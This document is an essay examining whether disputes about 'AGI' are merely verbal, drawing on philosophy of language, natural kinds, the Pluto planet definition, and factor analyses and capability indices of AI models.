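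Suppose the factory's belt carries bleggs and rubes in equal numbers, and that 98% of rubes and 2% of bleggs contain palladium. A worker who knows nothing about an object has one bit of uncertainty about its ore, the same as for a coin toss. Learning that the object is a blegg reduces this to about 0.14 bits, so the label provides about 0.86 bits of information. If the worker has already assayed the ore, the label adds no information about it.

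A label can also contain less information than the properties behind it. Yudkowsky says that only 92% of hard bleggs contain vanadium. A worker who has felt that a blegg is hard shouldn't raise the estimate to 98% when reminded that it is a blegg.

How useful the label is depends on which properties the worker already knows. Suppose that 95% of bleggs and 5% of rubes glow, whatever their ore. Among 1,000 bleggs and 1,000 rubes, 20 bleggs and 980 rubes contain palladium, and about 68 of those 1,000 palladium objects glow. A worker who knows only that an object contains palladium should therefore put the chance of a glow at about 7%. If a colleague adds that it is a blegg, the chance rises to 95%. The label was useless for predicting the ore after the assay, but it helps a great deal in predicting the glow because the worker hasn't seen the shape and fur that it summarises. Once the worker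 has seen them, the label is useless for predicting the glow too. Similarly, a person who knows only one of a model's test scores could learn a good deal from a careful expert's verdict that the model is AGI.

### Do the properties fix the label?

People rarely apply a written rule when they call a machine intelligent. An engineer who has worked with a model for a month may call it AGI partly because of how well it recovers from its own mistakes. If no test recorded this, her verdict contains information that the scores don't. A defender of the argument can ask her to describe what she saw and add it to X, which would make the verdict redundant again. That reply is fair, but it assumes she can put what she noticed into words.

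Vague words seem to be another exception. Parfit (1984) imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which would replace a few of Parfit's memories and character traits with Napoleon's. Parfit would clearly survive the flipping of one switch, but flipping them all would produce a person wholly like Napoleon. It is hard to believe that any single switch could make the difference between survival and death, or that removing one grain could turn a heap of sand into something else. Parfit observes that when people can't say whether sixteen grains make a heap, they don't blame their own ignorance. A series of AI models, each slightly better than the last, could produce the same difficulty for "AGI". But a rule can have three results, "yes", "no" and "borderline", and the answer can still be calculated from the properties.

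Discussion questions from a philosophy course at New York University raise the worry that if Parfit's test makes the question of the Ship of Theseus empty, it may make most philosophical questions empty too. Everyone accepts that a ship is nothing more than its parts and their arrangement, yet philosophers still argue about whether it remains the same ship after its owners replace its planks one by one. This is a reason to suspect that the test proves too much, but it isn't a refutation, because people can argue for centuries about an empty question.

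Parfit did not think questions about identity had to be empty. He imagined a Japanese woman who seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, including where she buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. Archaeologists dig there and find it in ground that nobody has disturbed for 2,000 years. If most people could make predictions like that, he thought, it might be reasonable to believe in something like a soul that passes from one body to another. The question "Is she the same person as the warrior?" would then have an answer that a complete description of the two bodies left out. Parfit rejected souls because he saw no such evidence.

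The claim that a question is empty is therefore partly a claim about what exists. Someone who thinks intelligence is an extra ingredient, beyond what a machine does and how it does it, may be right, but they need to say what that ingredient would be.

### Which properties must be on the list?

Most evidence about AI systems concerns what they do. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a complete record of what a system does, and would do, can still leave open whether it is intelligent, meaning roughly that it has thought or reason. He was arguing against a successor to Turing's test that defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

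Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour but doesn't think. A person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might choose those that one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block said that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer has already thought of any clever pun it makes.

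One objection is that Block merely gave "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about inner workings. He replied with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. People who discover this stop thinking Jones is a genius, and they don't believe they have changed the meaning of "genius". Block also didn't require a machine to work as people do. He thought Martians with very different mental machinery could be intelligent, and that only some ways of producing sensible behaviour rule intelligence out. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" his own machine lacked.

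Another objection is that the machine is impossible. Block took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10^1500 ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine's impossibility doesn't matter, because a single conceivable exception refutes a claim about what intelligence is.

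The size of the store does matter for judging real systems, however. No real machine can store every conversation, so one that copes with a wide enough range of unfamiliar questions must be doing more than looking up complete answers. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of how it works, though not proof. Block warned that this evidence could mislead, because ordinary people get bored and misread things, and a smaller store of conversations with a few tricks might be enough to match them.

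Philosophers also disagree about what the example shows. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a full enough description of behaviour would settle whether a machine is intelligent.

The emptiness argument holds either way, but if Block is right, X has to include how a system works. Knowing this is also useful in practice, because a person and a machine with a one-hour store of conversations could have identical records for the first hour and differ completely in the next minute. The programmers could extend the store, but it would still end somewhere. Block pointed out that people eventually die too, but that doesn't help anyone predict what the machine will do in minute 61.

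No one can yet give such a complete list for a frontier model. Outsiders rarely learn much about how the model works, and even the behavioural tests have gaps, as they did for Astra. Today's arguments about AGI therefore don't meet the conditions of premise 2, and some may really be about properties that nobody has measured.

### When someone acts on the label

The result I(Y; L | X) = 0 applies to a person who observes a label. It doesn't cover what happens when someone attaches a label and other people act on it. Statisticians write that intervention as do(L), using notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. P(Y | X, L) is the probability of an outcome among systems with properties X that have the label. P(Y | X, do(L)) is its probability if someone gives the label to a system with properties X, regardless of the rule for assigning labels.

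Imagine a foundation that promises $1 million to the first team whose system a panel declares to be AGI. The panel follows a published rule. Anyone who knows the rule and the system's properties can predict the declaration, so hearing it provides no information. Yet if the panel had withheld the label from the very same system, the team would have received nothing. If L = 1 means that the panel applies the label and L = 0 that it doesn't, then

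P(paid | X, do(L = 1)) = 1

P(paid | X, do(L = 0)) = 0

This is consistent with the earlier result. As long as the panel follows its rule, two systems with identical properties always get the same label, so observation alone can't show how much the label matters.

Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3. A label can change what happens to a system even if it adds no information about it. Yudkowsky writes that "The points in thingspace don't move around when we redraw a boundary", meaning that renaming objects doesn't change their properties. Renaming a blegg doesn't change the ore inside it, but even in his factory the name determines which bin it goes into. Similarly, if the old club in Parfit's example left money in a bank account, whether the new club is "the same" may determine who can spend it, which would give the members a good reason to argue.

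But the announcement has these effects whether or not it is correct. A panel that misapplied its rule would still move the $1 million. The club's members can also settle their argument by agreeing on what "same club" means in the bank's terms, without discovering any new fact about clubs.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers separates arguments about words from other arguments that usually seem pointless by asking whether agreeing on meanings would settle them. He starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. If someone offered a prize that depended on the answer, agreeing on the meaning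 of "go round" would settle who wins. The exact position of one particle is also normally unimportant, though the path of an asteroid heading for Earth might depend on it. But agreeing on the meanings of words would not reveal where the particle is.

### Banning the word

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. People often can't define their words, so his test, the method of elimination, doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, they can argue about that instead; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

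Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife, but a disagreement about whether Pluto is a planet may disappear once both sides stop using the word "planet".

Two engineers, Ruth and Colin, might have the same test records for a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Ruth says it is and Colin says it isn't. If they agree to avoid the terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "truly intelligent", they might still disagree about several things.

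| A sentence they might still dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "It could keep a school's accounts for a year without supervision." | A trial |
| "It mostly recalls solutions from its training data." | Research into how it works |
| "Its maker should not release it." | Evidence about harms, and perhaps a moral argument |
| "It has conscious experiences." | Philosophers disagree about what would |
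| "Most researchers would apply the banned word to it." | A survey, which would only be about the word |

A newly found disagreement might have nothing to do with the original dispute, so Chalmers suggests asking whether resolving it, either way, would also resolve the original. If Ruth would give up the label after a failed trial with the school's accounts, and Colin would accept it after a successful one, their dispute about AGI was at least partly about the model's ability to do the job. If both would keep their original verdicts whatever the result, they are arguing about something else.

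When a dispute concerns rival definitions, Chalmers recommends giving each its own name. Ruth might use "AGI₁" for a system that can do most paid work, while Colin uses "AGI₂" for one that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. They may agree that the model is AGI₁ and not AGI₂. Colin could still insist that AGI₂ is what AGI *really* is. Chalmers doubts that anything important depends on whether Colin is right, unless it matters how some community uses the word. He thinks it would be fetishistic for someone who knew everything else to still place great value on this one extra belief.

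The method works on disputes between particular people, so it can't show that the whole debate about AGI is verbal. Ruth and Colin may have a verbal dispute while two of their colleagues have a factual one using the same sentences. People can also *agree* only verbally, as Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman may have done when both suggested that AGI had arrived.

Chalmers allows an exception for words that may be so basic that a real disagreement can't be put any other way. If a language's only moral word were "good", its speakers could really disagree about whether an act was good, yet be unable to express that disagreement once the word was banned. Chalmers thinks that "ought", "conscious" and perhaps "exist" are like this in English, and he calls disputes about them "bedrock" disputes. He warns that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. If two people agree about an object's wheels,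 engine and use but disagree about whether it is a car, it would be absurd for either to claim that "car" expresses an indefinable basic concept.

"AGI" seems closer to "car", since every definition of it so far uses other words, such as jobs, tasks, skills or learning. "Intelligent" is harder to place, because a person who says that a machine isn't really intelligent may mean that it isn't conscious, and Chalmers would regard a dispute about consciousness as bedrock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that once people know what a system can detect, report and do, no real question about its consciousness remains. Ruth and Colin could therefore agree about all the test results and still disagree about whether their dispute is verbal.

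Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb, not a definition. To use it, Ruth and Colin already need some sense of which disputes are verbal, because they have to judge whether the new disagreement is itself about words. Chalmers also admits that he has no conclusive argument against critics who reject the idea of bedrock. These critics may see language as a web of connected terms, none more basic than the rest. Even if they are right, Ruth and Colin can still ban "AGI" and see what disagreement remains.

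### Arguing about how to use a word

Chalmers thinks some arguments about words are worth having. He reads the astronomers' debate about Pluto as a debate about how people *should* use "planet", given the word's role in science and culture. Which concept gets a familiar name affects the questions people ask and the conclusions they jump to.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people have such debates all the time, often without realising it. They begin with an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, though they reject the stereotype it relies on. A missionary arrives on an island where people also use "good" as a term of praise, but apply it to those who collect the most scalps. The missionary and the islanders clearly disagree. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good", since otherwise they would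 be talking past each other.

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell reply that two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each can use it in a way that recommends their own usage. In a simpler case, a local points out a man to a newcomer and says, "He's tall." Both can already see the man's height, so the newcomer learns only something about how people there use "tall". When speakers use a word in this way to make competing claims about how best to use it, Plunkett and Sundell call the exchange a metalinguistic negotiation.

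This may be what Colin is doing when he looks at the test results and says, "That isn't AGI." He may fear that employers who hear the label will stop checking the model's work. Ruth may fear that governments will ignore the model unless someone uses the label. They disagree about how to use a word and about what employers and governments are likely to do, and they could look for evidence on the second question.

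On this account, steps 1 to 3 of the emptiness argument can all be true while step 4 is false. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute "merely verbal" seems to imply that the parties should declare it over. Ruth and Colin would do better to say openly what they want to achieve with the word. They would have much less to negotiate if nobody would act differently on hearing the word.

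Marques criticizes this account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Both claims are plausible. It isn't necessary because two officials can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether to ban it. It isn't sufficient because two editors can negotiate whether "AGI" needs a hyphenated adjective without disagreeing about anything they value. If Colin objects to releasing the model, an account of how he uses "AGI" won't by itself explain why he thinks releasing it would be wrong.

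Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification backwards. On their view, as he presents it, speakers choose the best use of a word based on the social role it already has. In the case of AGI, he would worry that Colin withholds the label because of the reaction it would cause, when Colin should first ask whether the model's abilities justify that reaction. This seems right as advice to someone designing a definition, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a word tomorrow for an audience whose reaction is predictable.

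### Contested concepts and replacement concepts

If people argue about "AGI" because of what follows from the word, more test results may not end the argument. Aguilera Briones connects this to the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested". Competent users disagree about them endlessly because the concepts mix description with praise or blame, as "democracy" does when people use it to mean a good form of government. Rivals know that others use the word differently and use that fact to promote their own version.

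Intelligence fits much of this description. It has many parts, new cases can change how people understand it, and calling someone intelligent is usually a compliment. Aguilera Briones gives the example of a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He says researchers largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

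But he doesn't claim that intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions. One is that the rivals recognise a shared example of the concept at its best. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but most individual humans would fail some of the stricter definitions of AGI. "AGI" is also a recent technical term, and a field can sometimes end a dispute about such a term by agreeing on a standard. A long disagreement alone doesn't show that a concept is essentially contested, since people may never have tried to fix its meaning. Even if intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, Ruth and Colin can still separate description from evaluation by listing what the model does and then saying whether they admire it.

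The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was more interested in "explication", his word for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. One of his examples was "fish", a word that people once applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out. They could do this without discovering that earlier speakers had been wrong about what whales looked like or where they lived. The narrower concept was better for zoology because the animals it covers have more in common, so zoologists can say more that is true of all of them.

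One definition can be more useful than another for a given purpose, even when neither is the "true" meaning of the word. Aguilera Briones therefore asks what a concept of AGI would have to do and which candidates can do it, rather than what AGI really means. A definition based on whether a system can replace workers might help an economist predict wages, while one based on how quickly it learns might help a researcher predict its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

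The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. Someone puzzled about whether a machine thinks won't feel that giving "thinks" an exact new meaning has answered the question. A definition can also be exact without being informative. A company could define AGI as any system with a billion users, and anyone could check whether a system qualified, but they would learn little about what it can do. Carnap's requirement that the new concept be useful rules out some definitions of this kind, but a definition that is useless to scientists may still help the company sell its product.

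Different purposes may also require different replacements for the term "AGI". Chalmers would accept several concepts, each with its own name, because the economist and the researcher don't need to agree on which one deserves to be called "AGI". They can publish careful results about AGI₁ and AGI₂, but headlines will probably call both "AGI".

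## Are some boundaries less arbitrary than others?

How arbitrary a boundary is depends partly on the things it divides, which nobody can learn by studying the word. People define "dog" in slightly different ways without much trouble, because almost no animal is a dog under one definition and something else under another. Differences in definition cause trouble when many cases fit one definition but not another. If every system that met one definition of AGI also met the others, it would hardly matter that headlines use the same word for all of them.

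### Boiling water

Water boils at 100°C at sea level. The number is a convention, since the same temperature is 212 on Fahrenheit's scale, but boiling is a physical change. Heating a kilogram of water from 0°C to 100°C takes about 420 kilojoules, and turning it into steam takes more than five times as much, while the temperature stays at 100°C. The steam fills about 1,600 times the space. Density, compressibility and the ability to dissolve salt all change together, so someone who learns only that a sample has boiled can predict a lot about it. Nothing like this happens at 60°C, where a cook might draw the line between warm and hot water.

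Even this boundary depends on conditions. Water boils at about 70°C on top of Everest. Above roughly 218 times normal air pressure, as in some power stations, it doesn't boil at all. It gradually becomes less dense as it heats, with no point at which liquid becomes gas.

### Kinds and clusters

Philosophers call a category a "natural kind" if it reflects the structure of the world more than the interests of the people doing the sorting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), members of a natural kind should share properties and support predictions about one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "dog" with "round and green things". Someone who hears that there is a dog next door can predict that it has a heart and will probably bark at the postman, but hearing that something is round and green supports no such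 predictions.

On a strict view, there also can be no smooth transition from one natural kind to another. The chemical elements meet this standard, because a chlorine atom has 17 protons, an argon atom has 18, and no atom has a number in between. John Locke thought real species would have gaps between them too. He saw only gradual differences between the kinds people had named, so he concluded that people had drawn the lines themselves.

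Many biological categories would fail Locke's test. Richard Boyd proposed a looser one, under which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species resemble one another because they inherit similar genes and face similar dangers. Hardly anyone is taller than 2.5 metres, for example, because most children inherit more ordinary heights and the disorders that cause extreme growth often shorten lives. No single property has to be essential, and the category's edges are vague, but it still supports predictions. A dog that has three legs and never barks is still a dog, and a vet can predict where its liver is.

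A vague boundary would not make AGI an arbitrary category. If one underlying improvement let machines reason, remember, plan and learn, "AGI" could be as useful a word as "dog", even if nobody could say which model was the first AGI.

Carl Craver challenges Boyd's account by arguing that people partly decide by convention where one mechanism ends and another begins. Matthew Slater would drop the mechanism and ask only whether the cluster is stable enough to support predictions. Slater's version is easier to apply to AI models, because researchers can check whether scores are correlated without knowing why. But knowing the mechanism would help them foresee when a cluster will break up, which is useful because AI systems change quickly.

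### Whales and borders

A whale belongs to more than one cluster. It has fins and lives in the sea, as fish do, and it has lungs and tiny hairs, as mammals do. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea. He has a Ministry of Dag on the coast, staffed by people who work on ships, and an inland ministry for animals that people hunt on horseback. He wants to know which ministry should be in charge of whale oil. Even if he accepted everything the traveller taught him about genetics over ten years, he could still choose the Ministry of Dag because its staff work on ships.

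Alexander concludes that whales having hairs is a fact, but that "whales are not a kind of fish" is negotiable. He compares categories to national borders. A United Nations committee that gave Tel Aviv to a Palestinian state would be making a terrible decision, but not a factual error. In his view, a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be bad in the same way, because it would serve nobody's goals. Those goals needn't involve prediction. Alexander wrote the essay to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, and he thought relieving suffering was reason enough.

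Zack Davis replied to Alexander in 2019 and again, with more of the mathematics, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He objects that people routinely use categories to infer things they haven't observed, whereas nobody uses a country's border to work out a place's longitude from its latitude. When a sailor shouts that there is a dolphin in the water, the rest of the crew can predict its fins and tail before they see it. Moving the boundary of "dolphin" changes those predictions and can make them wrong.

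In one of Davis's examples, a person has to estimate a number that someone has picked at random from 1 to 8. The best guess is the average, 4.5, and the expected squared error is 5.25. A helper could say whether the number is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower half or the upper half. Either hint rules out four of the eight numbers, so either gives exactly one bit of information. But the even numbers average 5, and the expected squared error after hearing "even" is

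((2 − 5)² + (4 − 5)² + (6 − 5)² + (8 − 5)²) / 4 = 5

The result for "odd" is also 5, so this hint barely helps. The numbers from 1 to 4 average 2.5, and the error after hearing "lower half" is only

((1 − 2.5)² + (2 − 2.5)² + (3 − 2.5)² + (4 − 2.5)²) / 4 = 1.25

Davis then returns to Yudkowsky's factory and describes each object by its blueness, its egg shape and whether it contains vanadium. Without any information about the next object, a machine predicts these features with an expected squared error of 13.63. Sorting objects into bleggs, rubes and "other" reduces the error to 1.38, while categories with gerrymandered boundaries reduce it only to 4.12.

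Davis accepts that people choose what they want to predict. Dolphins cluster with fish on some properties and with other mammals on others, without contradiction. But once someone has chosen the properties, the data determine which categories predict them best. Solomon's category easily meets this standard, since he wants to predict whether he will need a ship. Davis and Alexander therefore disagree less about whales than they seem to.

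They differ over boundaries that people prefer for reasons unrelated to prediction. Davis thinks the most likely reason is that the speaker benefits when other people predict badly. A commenter on Davis's post objected that a speaker who states the boundary openly deceives nobody, because listeners can adjust. Davis asked in reply whether lying would also stop being deceptive once listeners knew how often the speaker lied. The comparison seems flawed, because a listener who knows the unusual rule knows exactly which objects it misplaces, while a listener who knows only the rate of lying can't tell which statements are lies. Davis's title also claims too much, since courts use a birthday as the boundary of adulthood because anyone can check it, not because they want anybody to predict badly.

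His warning applies better to words that appear without their definitions. Investors who read a company's definition of AGI alongside its announcement can take that definition into account, but people who see only the headline will infer whatever they usually infer from "AGI", perhaps that the model could learn their job.

### Eight planets and a vote

Alexander also uses the planets to show that people set boundaries by fiat. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be round and have cleared its orbital neighbourhood. Pluto fails the last condition. Alexander points out that anyone can read about the rejected proposals and the politics behind the choice. But the vote doesn't prove that the boundary is arbitrary, since people can also vote for a line that already exists.

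Eight days before the vote, the astrophysicist Steven Soter submitted a paper that proposed a similar boundary and measured what lay on each side of it. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, divided each body's mass, M, by the total mass, m, of everything else that shares its orbital zone:

μ = M / m

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1,700,000 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 91,000 |
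| Neptune | 17.1 | 24,000 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 5,100 |
| Ceres | 0.00015 | 0.33 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 0.10 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.07 |

Mars has the lowest μ of the eight planets, but its μ is about 70,000 times Pluto's and 15,000 times that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Soter set his boundary at μ = 100 and called the number "somewhat arbitrary but not critical", because anything from about 10 to 1,000 would sort the bodies the same way. Mass alone doesn't explain the gap, since Mercury has only 25 times Pluto's mass but about a million times its μ. Soter's explanation is that the planets finished sweeping up or scattering the material around them, while the smaller bodies stopped growing part-way. These different histories are the sort of common cause that Boyd asked for.

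A later test gave the same result from different measurements. In *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, Margot (2015) used a body's mass, its orbit and the mass of its star to calculate whether the body could clear its orbital zone within a set time. A body must score at least 1 to count as a planet. All eight planets meet this threshold, and Pluto scores 0.028.

The astronomers also included roundness in their definition, but roundness has no such gap. The asteroid Vesta is 538 kilometres across and visibly lumpy, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas looks round at 395 kilometres. Soter asks whether a body stops being round when it departs from the ideal shape by 10% or by 1%, and finds nothing in nature that settles the question. The astronomers adopted both conditions in a single vote, though only one of them follows a gap.

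The gap also leaves open whether clearing an orbit is the right property to use. A geologist who studies how worlds form mountains may care more about roundness. Basri and Brown (2006), in *Planetesimals to Brown Dwarfs*, agree that clearing divides the Solar System into two distinct classes, but note that definitions based on orbits are hard to apply to planets that have been ejected from their systems. An ejected planet keeps its rocks and mass but loses the orbit that made it a planet. Soter replies that astronomers already classify by surroundings, since two moons are larger than Mercury and are called moons without objection.

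After Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres in 1801, textbooks listed it as a planet for four decades, until the number of known asteroids reached 15 in 1851 and the list of planets became unwieldy. Pluto's status as a planet weakened in the same way after 1992, when astronomers began to find other icy bodies near it. In both cases, astronomers learned which cluster the object belonged to by finding its neighbours.

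### Do abilities go together in machines?

To treat AGI as astronomers treat planets, researchers would need to show that machine abilities cluster and that some gap separates the systems that have them from the rest. The evidence on clustering comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor summarises this tendency in a single number. In its simplest form, the model is

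xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where xⱼ is a standardised score on test j, g is the general factor, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If g is also standardised and unrelated to eⱼ, it explains a share λⱼ² of the test's variance. With λ = 0.9 on every test, g would explain 81% of the variance.

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors were needed to explain differences in test scores. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They found that scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading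 and writing. Both results can be right, because three factors that correlate with one another will also produce a general one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to about 80 models and found that a single dimension captured about 80% of the variance in standard test scores.

Those models were far weaker than the ones people now argue about. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), a newer analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, also found that one general dimension explained most of the variation in scores. The second dimension, the "Claudiness" of the title, separated models that were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it.

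A general factor in machines is weaker evidence of a natural kind than it looks. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, samples of models usually mix small, old systems with large, new ones, and Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on their general factor. Epoch also raises the possibility that developers work on every popular test at once. If so, the correlation between test scores reflects what companies fund, and it could fade when they stop funding work on some of the tests. If skills generalise from one task to another, the correlation should also hold on tests that no developer has prepared for.

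Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that all the models lack. If every model in a sample scores zero on long-term memory, the memory test has no variance to explain. The general factor could then account for 90% of the variance on the other tests even if no model could remember its users from one day to the next. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with the jagged profile that GPT-5 showed across the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*.

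The jagged ability profiles of AI models surprised people who expected abilities that go together in humans to go together in machines. A commenter on the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* recalls that people expected any system able to do as many things as GPT to be able to do the other things people do on a computer. Instead, GPT could analyse differential equations better than most people with a mathematics degree and still fail to cite a reference correctly. The poster replied that the complaint about references was already going out of date. The remaining gaps may close too, but until they do, someone who hears that a model is "intelligent" and assumes it has the other abilities of intelligent people will often be wrong.

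Even a perfect general factor wouldn't supply a boundary. In Davis's factory, once you know that an object is a blegg, you learn nothing more about its shape from its colour. In the model above, the general factor, g, is a number that plays the same role as the label. Once you know g, you learn nothing more about one test from the score on another. This shows that the abilities vary together, but it doesn't divide models into two groups, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't divide people into the large and the small.

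### No empty stretch on the scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available place to look for a gap. Epoch AI combines results from many tests by assuming that a model's expected score on each one is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's overall capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Because every model and every test gets a position on one scale, Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests.

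On this scale, Epoch puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, o1 (December 2024) at 142, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Progress at the frontier sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Other models fall between these four, and the scale has no gap like the one between Ceres and Mars. A line for AGI at 140, 155 or 170 would have models just above and just below it, either now or soon.

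This is good evidence against a gap in overall test performance, but the index can't reveal clusters of separate abilities because Epoch's formula assumes that a single number describes each model. The index also doesn't mark a human level, which would be hard to add because people differ so much and a system with uneven abilities overtakes them at different times in different skills.

Without a gap, small changes in a definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can be enough to disqualify a system. Suppose a definition requires 90% success and a system scores exactly 90%. If one task in every hundred changes from a kind the system always completes to a kind it always fails, its score falls to 89% and it is no longer AGI.

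The system's performance has hardly changed, though. When scores run from 0 to 1, replacing a fraction d of the tasks can't change the average by more than d. Majumdar's result is therefore less worrying for capabilities than for labels. A label is fragile when many cases lie near its boundary. Soter's threshold for planets has so few cases near it that he could multiply it by ten without reclassifying any planet.

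### Thresholds without gaps

A boundary can matter even where there is no gap. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron that splits an atom leads on average to k further splittings. When k is below 1, the expected total that begins with one splitting is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each neutron in a reactor produces k new neutrons on average, a chain started by one neutron has an expected total of 1 + k + k² + … neutrons. This sum is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, but it has no limit when k is 1. Even if an operator raises k past 1 very slowly, the behaviour above 1 is different in kind because the reaction grows instead of dying out. A steady rise in the Epoch index is compatible with a similar threshold somewhere along it.

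In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the human level on similar grounds. He grants that breadth and skill are continuous, but calls the human level a natural place to draw the line because of its economic effects. An AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and growth might accelerate. This is a reasonable prediction, but a system with uneven abilities would make that change one occupation at a time, and there might be no single year in which it happened.

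Todd would prefer people to name more specific thresholds, such as the automation of AI research. This could happen before machines can do most other jobs, and it could speed up everything that follows. He suggests defining it as the point at which a laboratory's progress would slow down more if it stopped using the AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. This is a much better operational definition than most definitions of AGI provide, though a laboratory is unlikely to dismiss all its researchers to test it.

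The chain reaction suggests that even this may be the wrong quantity. Suppose each improvement in an AI system helps it find further improvements r times as large. The important boundary would then be r = 1, where successive gains stop shrinking. "Without people" is at best a proxy for r, because a laboratory could pass this boundary with people still on the staff, if they and the AI worked well together. It could also stay below the boundary after dismissing its last researcher, if good ideas were getting harder to find or experiments had to wait for chips.

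Learning continually on the job is another candidate, and it looks more like one of Boyd's clusters. Writing before Astra's release, Todd said that AI systems were worse than almost all humans at learning from experience that went back further than about a week. He also said they struggled with anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redo a bathroom. These weaknesses may have one cause. If so, a system that learned from its work as an employee does should improve at many long tasks together, and researchers could test whether it did. The transition might still be gradual, since systems can differ in how much they retain and for how long. Some software already keeps notes for a model, which makes it harder to separate systems that learn continually from those that don't.

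Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the search for a decisive threshold. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), written after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model AGI, they argue that no level of capability will produce sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and had immediate consequences. Useful technologies spread slowly because firms have to build products around them and reorganise their work, which can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a definition of AGI based on what a system can do won't reveal when its economic effects will arrive, and that one based on those effects can be met only after they have happened, too late to serve as a warning.

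The argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, since a hospital, for example, won't change how it treats patients on the day a model passes 170 on Epoch's index. It is less persuasive about AI research, because a laboratory that builds a better model can use it to develop the next one without waiting for customers, regulators or a new generation of managers. Experiments and building data centres would still take time, and these delays might keep r below 1. Laboratories can investigate whether they do by measuring how much each new model speeds up their research and whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

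## Can capabilities be measured before the concept is settled?

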